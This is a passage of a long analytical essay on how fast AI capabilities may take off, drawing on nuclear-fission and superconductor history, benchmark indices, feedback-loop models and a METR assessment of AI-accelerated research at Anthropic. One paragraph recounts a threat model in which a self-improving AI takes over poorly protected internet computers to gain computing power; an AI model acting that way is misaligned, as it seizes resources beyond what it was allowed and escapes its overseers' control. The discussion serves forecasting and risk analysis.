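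He didn't think the chimpanzee was good evidence against his view. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and hardly at all for making tools or sharing knowledge. Small changes could therefore greatly improve abilities that evolution had barely selected for. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they should find the equivalent changes earlier.

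Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a breakthrough always has an earlier version of some kind, but that version may have almost none of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was nearly critical and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have, but much less than a tenth of humans' influence on the world.

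The pile supports part of each man's argument. If AI research works like a pile below the threshold, each improvement that people make leads to two improvements in total when *k* is 0.5 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *k* rises slowly, there will be a period when AI speeds up research a great deal but still needs people, as Christiano expects. If *k* goes from 0.5 to 1.1 in one step, there will be no such period. In Fermi's case, the last part of the rise took about a year.

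Neutron counts gave plenty of warning before the pile went critical, but power output gave none, and even the critical pile produced almost no power. Economic output may be a similarly poor guide to AI. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so output could stay on trend until an AI appeared that could act without anyone's permission. Christiano thought companies would find many uses for weaker AI in factories, chips and energy, and would come to invest trillions of dollars.

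Both men struggled to find bets that would settle the dispute, because their forecasts differed most about the very end. Christiano's forecast was also fast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again within perhaps six months, and once more within three. If that pattern continued, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year.

### AI Impacts' list of arguments

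AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) lists eleven arguments for a jump and replies to each. Several concern topics that Yudkowsky and Christiano debated, such as feedback and human evolution. The most important of the others concern thresholds, a missing insight and surplus computing power. AI Impacts found none of the eleven convincing but called the question open.

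**Thresholds.** Boats can improve gradually until one can reach the next island, which suddenly makes boats much more valuable. AI might likewise become far more valuable once it can do a whole job without help, or once it is slightly better than people instead of slightly worse.

AI Impacts replies with an example about guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful when its bullets reached 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who could make only slower guns would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it would be much faster than any other, but also much more expensive, so buyers would get little more for their money. The bomb fits this pattern, since its power per kilogram jumped but its power per dollar did not clearly do so. As for competing with people, AI Impacts notes that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake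 them at different times in different tasks.

The reply works only if manufacturers know that the threshold exists and roughly how to reach it. Nobody spent money on a fission bomb in 1935, however valuable it would have been. If AI developers don't know which ability they are missing, they can't invest in it early enough to eliminate the advantage.

Intelligence may depend on something simple, in which case a single discovery would supply most of what AI lacks. Evolution seems to have produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which some people take as a sign that it is simple. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. Anyone arguing for a jump on these grounds therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions.

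*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay from a project that mapped disagreements about AI risk, separates two ideas within this argument. The first is that there may be only a few breakthroughs left, in which case each will be large. If all are the same size, the last of three provides a third of the remaining progress, while the last of a hundred provides 1%. The second is that the last step may be a "missing gear", a part without which the others hardly work. The essay's example is a computer copy of a human brain, since a copy that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Such a step can cause a jump even if it is the last of a hundred.

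The essay counts three major approaches to AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. Nobody has a good way to count the ones that remain. AI Impacts also mentions that deep learning may already be the missing insight and may mainly need more hardware.

Surplus computing power could make AI progress jump. If good AI software arrives when there are already many fast computers, it can spread to all of them at once. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines a slowly improving AI that takes over badly protected computers on the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made the AI only ten times as good at improving itself, that might be enough to take it over the threshold, like adding uranium to a pile. Human ancestors' brains, by contrast, took about five million years to grow five times as large.

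One of several arguments AI Impacts discusses concerns the difference between training an AI and running it. Suppose a company trains a system on 10,000 machines, and the finished system runs on ten. On the day training ends, the company can run a thousand copies. But it could already do this with the previous system, so the new copies replace a thousand slightly worse ones. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which can be copied to millions of computers overnight but only replaces the player people already had. It concludes that copying can magnify a jump but can't create one. And if adding hardware is such an easy way to improve AI, developers should already be using a great deal of it.

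This is the most convincing of the three replies, as long as earlier AI systems already use most of the suitable hardware. AI Impacts accepted that human-level software appearing in 2018 would have been far better than what most computers were running, and would probably have spread fast.

Nearly all the replies also rely on jumps being rare. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called the general rate extremely low. By 2020 its survey had found such jumps in more than half of its trends. Those trends were not a fair sample, but the argument that few inventions cause jumps is weaker now than it was in 2018.

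### Technologies that need all their parts

In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Sammy Martin tried to explain when jumps happen. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns, for example, were easier to use than crossbows but slower and much less accurate, and they improved over centuries. Martin thought there were two exceptions: technologies that fail completely until all the parts are in place, and fields with so few people that one team can make several advances before anyone else makes the first. He thought powered flight was partly an example of each.

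Martin didn't expect AGI research to be neglected, since AGI would be enormously valuable. Christiano attributed an earlier surprise in AI to neglect. The Go program AlphaGo seemed to come from nowhere because a large laboratory had taken up a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. If AGI research isn't neglected, a jump to AGI would have to come from a technology that fails until it is complete. Martin's main example of such a technology was the bomb. He wrote that if the Manhattan Project had possessed uranium centrifuges but not the Monte Carlo method for simulating implosion, it would have ended up with some mostly useless metal.

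The history is wrong in several ways. The Manhattan Project separated uranium-235 with electromagnets and by diffusion, after abandoning centrifuges before they supplied any material for a bomb. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another along a gun barrel. It didn't use implosion, which was for plutonium made in reactors. Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to estimate results, only in 1946. Wartime physicists calculated implosions step by step with punched-card machines.

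A better example is plutonium without implosion. In 1944 the project's physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design, because the chain reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. Without implosion, their plutonium would have been almost useless for a bomb. Martin's general point therefore still holds for the plutonium bomb, despite the correction. But the United States would still have had the uranium bomb, which shows that a technology can need a complete set of parts even when more than one set would work.

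The larger problem is that a technology can need all its parts and still be weak when it first works. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could not fly until its wings, engine and controls all worked together, and even then it was slow and could fly only a short way. The bomb was different because fission releases far more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives. For AI to jump as the bomb did, it would have to fail without its last part and be far better than existing systems once that part was added.

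Martin defined a jump in AI as a switch to a new growth mode, borrowing Hanson's term for economies. This definition requires a lasting change in the growth rate, which AI Impacts' survey gives little reason to expect after a jump.

Martin expected AI to improve fast but without a jump. He thought the dispute came down to how AGI would work internally. He illustrated this with four abilities that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered missing from AI: understanding language as people do, building on earlier learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. If an AI had three of these abilities but was poor at the fourth, Christiano would expect it to be nearly as capable as one with all four, while Yudkowsky would expect it to be far less capable. Martin leaned towards Christiano's view but wasn't sure how much to trust his intuition.

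### Sudden arrival and explosive aftermath

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two claims that people often discuss as one. The first is that AGI will arrive suddenly, after a long period in which AI systems matter little. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes this as a jump to AGI rather than from it. The second is that AGI, however it arrives, will then improve explosively. Either could be true without the other. For example, AGI might arrive suddenly but then improve slowly because further progress is hard.

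*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* makes a similar distinction and uses it to sort the main positions, as its writers understood them:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump around AGI, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explosive self-improvement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no slower doublings first | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Takes years or longer to double |
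| Many AI systems of similar power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano thus disagree about AI's arrival, to which the comparison with the bomb is mostly relevant. They agree about the aftermath, but Hanson disagrees with them both, and the comparison with the pile is more relevant there.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is among those who doubt that AI able to improve itself would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that discoveries get harder to make. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument cites an estimate that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put in far more researchers and money.

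That fall in productivity may not be enough to stop an explosion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If chips had been doing the research, they would easily have supplied eighteen times the effort, even if their contribution had grown only a small fraction as fast as their power. Thorstad's other objection, bottlenecks, is harder to answer. Faster thinking doesn't make building a chip factory much faster, and one slow step can hold back all the others. For AI that improves only its own software, the slow step might be experiments, which need computing time.

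### Who has changed their mind

Yudkowsky has changed his argument more than his conclusion. In 1998 he coined "seed AI" for a first system that would begin rewriting itself. By 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which makes the speed of the explosion an empirical question. In 2017, in a reply quoted in Martin's essay, he said he would now talk about "capability gain" in general, with self-improvement as only one source. He pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very fast without rewriting themselves.

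In 2021 he also admitted that his expectations had been wrong, but in a direction that doesn't help his opponents. He said that AI's development between 2015 and 2020 had differed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own had.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual progress, though he told Alexander that he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

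## AI progress since 2012: jumps, changes of rate and growth

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano had to argue mostly from analogies, because nobody had a good measure of general ability in AI. Several now exist, so researchers can look for jumps and changes of rate in AI progress, as AI Impacts did for explosives and superconductors.

### Image recognition and chess

The best-known early candidate for a jump is AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Programs had five guesses per photograph, and the winner's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to about 16%. At 2.4 points a year, a gain of nearly ten points would have taken four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Two contests are weak evidence of a trend, but AI Impacts also found that the jump was equal to less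 than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

AlexNet was a neural network, a kind of program that researchers had worked on for decades. It was large, and its makers trained it on graphics chips with over a million labelled photographs. It changed the direction of AI research without any new basic science or a historic jump.

Chess programs improved more smoothly. Between 1984 and 2018, AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest departure from the trend, in 2008, was equal to about four years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, which felt sudden because steadily improving programs had just passed the best human.

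### One scale for many tests

A benchmark, or standard test for AI, has a short useful life. Early systems score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, and at either end the test can't separate good systems from better ones. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

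1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to ability. If *α* is 0.1, a model whose ability is 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, one whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one 20 points above it scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

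The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Steady gains on this scale need rapidly growing inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective training compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms).

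### The change of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is also very uncertain.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Epoch AI puts o1-mini at 136.6, which is 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten months, but it took less than three. By AI Impacts' method, the jump is therefore about seven months of progress, or between two and nine months given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score.

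A ten-year jump would have required a score of about 212 on the index. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, scores rose only 52 points in total from GPT-4 in March 2023 (122) to the leading model of November 2026 (174). Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small in a field that already moves fast, just as it made the bomb's jump look enormous.

The change of rate has mattered much more than the step in September 2024. If the index had kept rising by 8 points a year from June 2024, it would have reached about 149 by November 2026. The actual index was 25 points higher, about three years ahead of that trend. The step accounts for about five of the 25 points, and faster progress afterwards accounts for the rest.

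The estimated change of rate came in April, five months before the first reasoning models. A small jump could explain the gap. If a jump and a steeper slope arrive together, and a statistician fits two lines that meet at a corner, the corner will fall too early, where the new line, extended backwards, meets the old one. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of 3 points would move the corner back by about five months. When Epoch AI compared several kinds of curve, the best fit on three of its four measures used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for the reasoning models.

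The pace has been steady since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The score of 174 in November 2026 is five to seven points above that trend. This may be another small jump, the start of a faster trend, or the result of a revision. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points.

### Were reasoning models a fundamental breakthrough?

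Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, letting a model attempt many problems and strengthening the reasoning that led to right answers. DeepMind's Go programs had used reinforcement learning years earlier, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models do better when asked to work step by step. Since neither idea was new, reasoning models probably aren't a fundamental breakthrough in the strict sense. They are more like the first transatlantic flight, in which existing methods together became good enough to take over a record.

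On the other side, OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1's accuracy kept rising with more training of this kind and more time to think. That gave developers a second way to turn computing power into ability, besides training larger models on more text. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl called reasoning models a major advance in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), and noted that the gains had come largely without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that other clever techniques remain to be found.

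Whether the faster rate lasts depends partly on its cause. While reinforcement learning is 1% of the cost of making a model, a company can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total cost. Once it is half the cost, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If this cheap scaling explained the faster trend, progress should slow as reinforcement learning becomes a large share of the cost, much as the record for superconductors slowed after 1988. The index showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

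### Time horizons and single tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in a more natural unit, the length of tasks a system can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software. The horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, according to Globaia. Epoch AI estimates that progress on this measure also sped up in 2024, by 40% in October, which is less than half the acceleration in the index.

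METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer show a jump just when one might matter most. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to estimate the time horizon beyond this limit for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The paper converts the model's gain on the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours for the previous model to 87 hours.

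Making eight months of progress in two would be a jump of about six months, close to the size of the 2024 jump. If each doubling takes 129 days, 2.86 doublings would take a year, and the jump would be ten months. Both figures depend on the old relation between the two measures still holding far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

The score on a single test can jump much further than a general index. Suppose the best score on a new test goes from 1% to 60% in six months. A general index rising by 14 points a year gains only seven points in that time.

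The formula for benchmark scores shows how both can be true. On a test with an *α* of 0.5, a model's score goes from 8% to 92% as its ability rises by ten points, which takes about nine months at the recent rate. Steady progress would produce the rise from 1% to 60% only if *α* were about 0.7. A test with such a rise may be that steep, or AI systems may have improved much faster at its kind of problem than at most other things. Better software around a model can also raise its score.

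Forecasters can learn little about general ability from a leap on one test. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in the ten months to October 2025, leading models' scores rose from about 5% to 25% on one very hard set of expert questions and from 75% to 85% on an easier one. Neither increase alone shows how much the models had improved.

### When AI does the research

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, distinguishes two ways that faster AI progress could speed up economic growth.

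In the first, AI replaces workers in producing goods. Machines can then make more machines without waiting for a new generation of people. If machines worth $100 produce $30 of output a year after wear and tear, and their owners reinvest half, the stock of machines and its output will grow by 15% a year for as long as those numbers hold. This would be a new growth mode in Hanson's sense, with a constant rate several times the old one.

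If AI also does research, the machines themselves keep getting better, and the growth rate can keep rising. Whether it does depends on a race between more research effort and harder problems. Economists often write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, *λ* is how much extra effort helps, and *β* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, *R* depends on how good the technology already is. Let *R* = *A*^*m*. The growth rate of technology is then

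*A*^(*λm* − *β*)

It rises over time if *λm* is greater than *β*. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with *b* equal to *λm* − *β*.

Suppose that *λ* and *m* are both 1, so that doubling the technology doubles research effort, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If *β* is 0.5, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, and the formula gives an infinite level of technology in under three and a half years. If *β* is 1.5, the next doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so there is no explosion even though AI still does all the research.

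Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could speed up world growth about tenfold, as the industrial revolution did, and found this plausible if AI can replace human labour in most work. Their main reason is that an economy can build more AI workers as it grows, which would restore the loop between output and population in Kremer's model. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they did not think anyone should be highly confident.

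Several weak feedback loops can also add up to a strong one. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition for this in 2026. AI can lead to better AI by improving algorithms (the research loop) and by earning money that buys more chips (the economic loop). Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the strengths of the loops can be added, and growth accelerates if the total is more than 1. A research loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would each fade out alone, but together they would accelerate growth. The economic loop is likely to be slower, because it takes time to earn the money and build the chip factories.

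### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to put numbers on the research loop, multiplying three quantities:

| Link in the loop | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in the efficiency of algorithms, relative to growth in research effort | 1 |
| Rise in effective research effort per ECI point | about 9% |
| ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) | 6.5 |

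The value of 1 comes from assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much engineers say AI has helped them since coding agents appeared. The product is about 0.6, well below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself, though the authors think it is rising.

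The answer could easily change. One estimate in their own list of evidence puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the top row becomes 2.1, the required productivity gain falls to about 7% per point, and the loop is already over the threshold. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed, and more effort for the same progress would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

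A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. As with a uranium pile, a strength of 0.6 multiplies the effect of outside inputs by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If staff and computing power kept growing at their old rates, AI progress in this model would eventually settle at about two and a half times its speed without the loop, which would be a change of rate but not an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which defines a reproduction number for AI research much like the multiplication factor *k*, also argues that progress can be rapid below the threshold, and adds that a system can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration.

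Crossing it might not start a lasting acceleration either. AI is best at research whose results are quick to check, such as making a program run faster. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that stage, training would still need half the original amount, and AI could reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Explosives after 1945 and superconductors after 1987 also had growth spurts.

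### Measurements inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback comes from one company, Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

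Scores for Anthropic's models, on the company's version of the capabilities index, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

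The doubling may not apply to AI as a whole. Globaia reports that the acceleration fell to a factor of 1.4 when METR added other companies' models to the data. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, part of its later speed was catch-up, like Europe's and Japan's growth after 1950. But if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

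It isn't clear what kind of change this was. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after, could fit the released models alone. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Other commentators whom Globaia cites still find that a one-off jump fits the data as well as a self-feeding loop does.

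If the pace of AI progress has doubled and stays there, 2027 will bring as much progress as about two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, it will bring four or five years' worth, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All six forecasters who ran the model in November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

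A loop of strength 0.6 could also produce about a doubling, so METR's result is consistent with the estimate that the feedback can't yet sustain itself. The result doesn't confirm that estimate, because the loop may have strengthened since then. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research.

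Anthropic's own measures point the same way but are harder to interpret. The company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and estimated that Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work and a person approves the result. Claude itself made many of the ratings behind these estimates. In October, staff using the best internal model said in quick polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

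The amount of code is a more reliable measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) estimated what this implies for research output. If coding was half of a researcher's work, and the two halves combine in the standard way, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. Output more than doubled in every model METR tried, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI may well write longer programs for the same job, which would lower the figure. Even if each researcher does more, the company may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

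### Output and productivity

None of this shows up clearly in the economy yet. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, not far from what steam added in Britain between 1830 and 1870.

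Executives may be poor forecasters of a technology that changes this fast, and output figures leave out much of what people get from free or cheap AI. Still, Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to grow by about 19% a year, and it has recently grown by around 3%.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This acceleration did not require any company's growth to speed up. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose, just as growth in total output does in Hanson's sum of growth modes. Once the faster-growing company dominates the total, the acceleration ends unless that company's own growth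 speeds up.

An industry that makes up 0.1% of world output and triples every year would reach 1% in about two years and 10% in about four, so small effects today don't rule out large ones soon. But its customers would have to find that much more use for AI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where answers are easy to check, without improving nearly as much at the work that makes up most of the economy. That would speed up AI research but not economic growth.

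## Hedging against fast AI progress

Nobody knows whether the recent speed-up in AI is a short burst or the start of much faster progress. People who think much faster progress is unlikely may still want to hedge against it by making some preparations, because being unprepared could do serious harm. Governments faced similar choices after the discoveries of fission and ceramic superconductors. They did very little about fission at first but rushed to back the ceramics.

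### A slow start on fission

In early 1939, before anyone had shown that fission releases neutrons, Szilard asked his colleagues to keep any such results secret so that Germany could not use them. The physicist Isidor Rabi took the request to Fermi, who dismissed it because he thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they may die of it.

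Szilard's plan failed because Joliot's group published its neutron results that spring, and the groups in New York then published theirs. In April the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant told the German army that nuclear explosives might be far more powerful than ordinary ones. A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 the New York physicists withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists tested less pure graphite and chose heavy water instead, which was extremely scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secret mattered, but keeping it had almost no downside.

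Szilard also wanted government support. He helped write a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 and Roosevelt received in October. Roosevelt set up a committee, which initially provided $6,000 for experiments. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about 300,000 times as much.

American officials took the bomb seriously only after British scientists reported in July 1941 that it was practical. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he visited from Britain in August and began lobbying American scientists. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October, two years after receiving the letter.

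Spending billions in 1939 would have made little sense, because nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. But a few hundred thousand dollars could have paid for better measurements of uranium-235, whose properties were the main unknown. Frisch and Peierls did more to show whether a bomb was possible with a short calculation than the American committee did in its first year.

The bomb project also outlasted its original purpose. Its founders wanted a bomb in case Germany built one. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

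### A rush into superconductors

In July 1987, six months after the discovery of the yttrium compound, President Reagan announced an eleven-point plan at a government conference in Washington on the commercial uses of superconductors. The plan included new research centres, looser antitrust rules for joint ventures and about $150 million of military spending over three years. Many Americans feared that Japan would turn the discovery into products first, and the conference organisers kept foreign officials out. Japan's government and industry opened a joint research centre a few months later. By 1990 the American government was spending about $130 million a year on ceramic superconductors, roughly three times as much as in 1987.

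Practical uses arrived much more slowly than funding. But little of the spending was clearly wasted, because some of it went into the long effort to make usable wire, and the fusion magnets of the 2020s depend on that work.

Rearranging other plans around the ceramics would have done more harm. Some people wanted to delay a giant American particle accelerator until it could use the new materials. The builders would have waited a very long time. When Europe's Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, its main magnets still used niobium-titanium.

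Backing superconductors too eagerly cost a few hundred million dollars, whereas two years of neglecting fission could have lost the Allies the war if Germany had been close to a bomb. This comparison supports hedging against fast AI progress, but only with measures as cheap as research grants. Some proposed hedges would delay useful technology, and the resulting losses could be far larger.

### Dividing effort between fast and slow progress

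Suppose that AI progress will be either fast, with probability *p*, or slow. A share *x* of all effort goes on preparing for the fast case and the rest on the slow one. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort on a case adds the same benefit. That benefit is proportional to *a* in the fast case and *b* in the slow case. The expected value of the effort is

*V* = *pa* ln *x* + (1 − *p*)*b* ln(1 − *x*)

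The best division is the one where moving a little effort from one case to the other gains nothing:

*pa*/*x* = (1 − *p*)*b*/(1 − *x*)

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| Chance of fast progress | *a* is 0.3 times *b* | *a* equals *b* | *a* is 5 times *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 11% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% | 83% |

The rule's percentages are only illustrative. The rule assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first bit of effort on any case very valuable, so it always gives every case some effort. If benefits instead rise with the square root of effort, a 10% chance of fast progress gets 1% of the effort if *a* equals *b* and 24% if *a* is five times *b*.

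The weights *a* and *b* matter as much as the probability. High stakes in the fast case raise *a*, but *a* is low if events would move too quickly for preparation to help. For work done today, *b* is low if people could do the same work later in the slow case. With logarithmic returns, extra effort helps most where others have done least, so if other people already give the fast case more than its share, the next person should work on the slow one.

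Ten per cent is also only an example. In 2022, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Anyone who puts *p* well above one half should plan for fast progress and hedge against slow progress.

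### What to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examined when work on a future danger does the most good. Long before a danger arrives, people see it less clearly and may solve the wrong problem, which is a reason to wait. But it is best to choose a field's direction early, before it becomes hard to change. Training and recruiting should also come early because they make later work more productive. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people hired in the final year can't replace ten people working for ten years.

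Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) accounted for uncertainty about when dangerous AI will come. He argued that people may be doing too little to prepare for it coming soon, even if that is unlikely, because if it does, nobody will have time to prepare later.

Extra safety work can be worth slightly more when aimed at an unlikely early arrival of dangerous AI than at a likely late one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives in two years and a 90% chance that it arrives in twenty, and that people do one unit of safety work each year. An extra unit today raises the total by 50% in the early case and 5% in the late one. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, the value of a small amount of extra work is proportional to the probability of the case divided by the total work done in it. That is 0.1/2, or 0.05, for the early case and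 0.9/20, or 0.045, for the late one.

This assumes that two years of work can achieve something, and that work aimed at one case is useless in the other. The second assumption is often false. For example, most of the $6,000 from Roosevelt's committee paid for graphite, which would have been useful whether the bomb took four years or forty.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers which problems people could leave to future AI systems. Highly capable and trustworthy AI could help with many, but some problems will arrive before it does, and others have a deadline. The paper's example of a deadline is an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives, which is feasible only beforehand because a country or company that already knows it will come out ahead has little reason to sign.

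### Comparing the hedges

The many proposed ways to prepare for fast AI progress differ in cost, in how easy they are to undo, and in whether they help with a jump, a change of rate or both.

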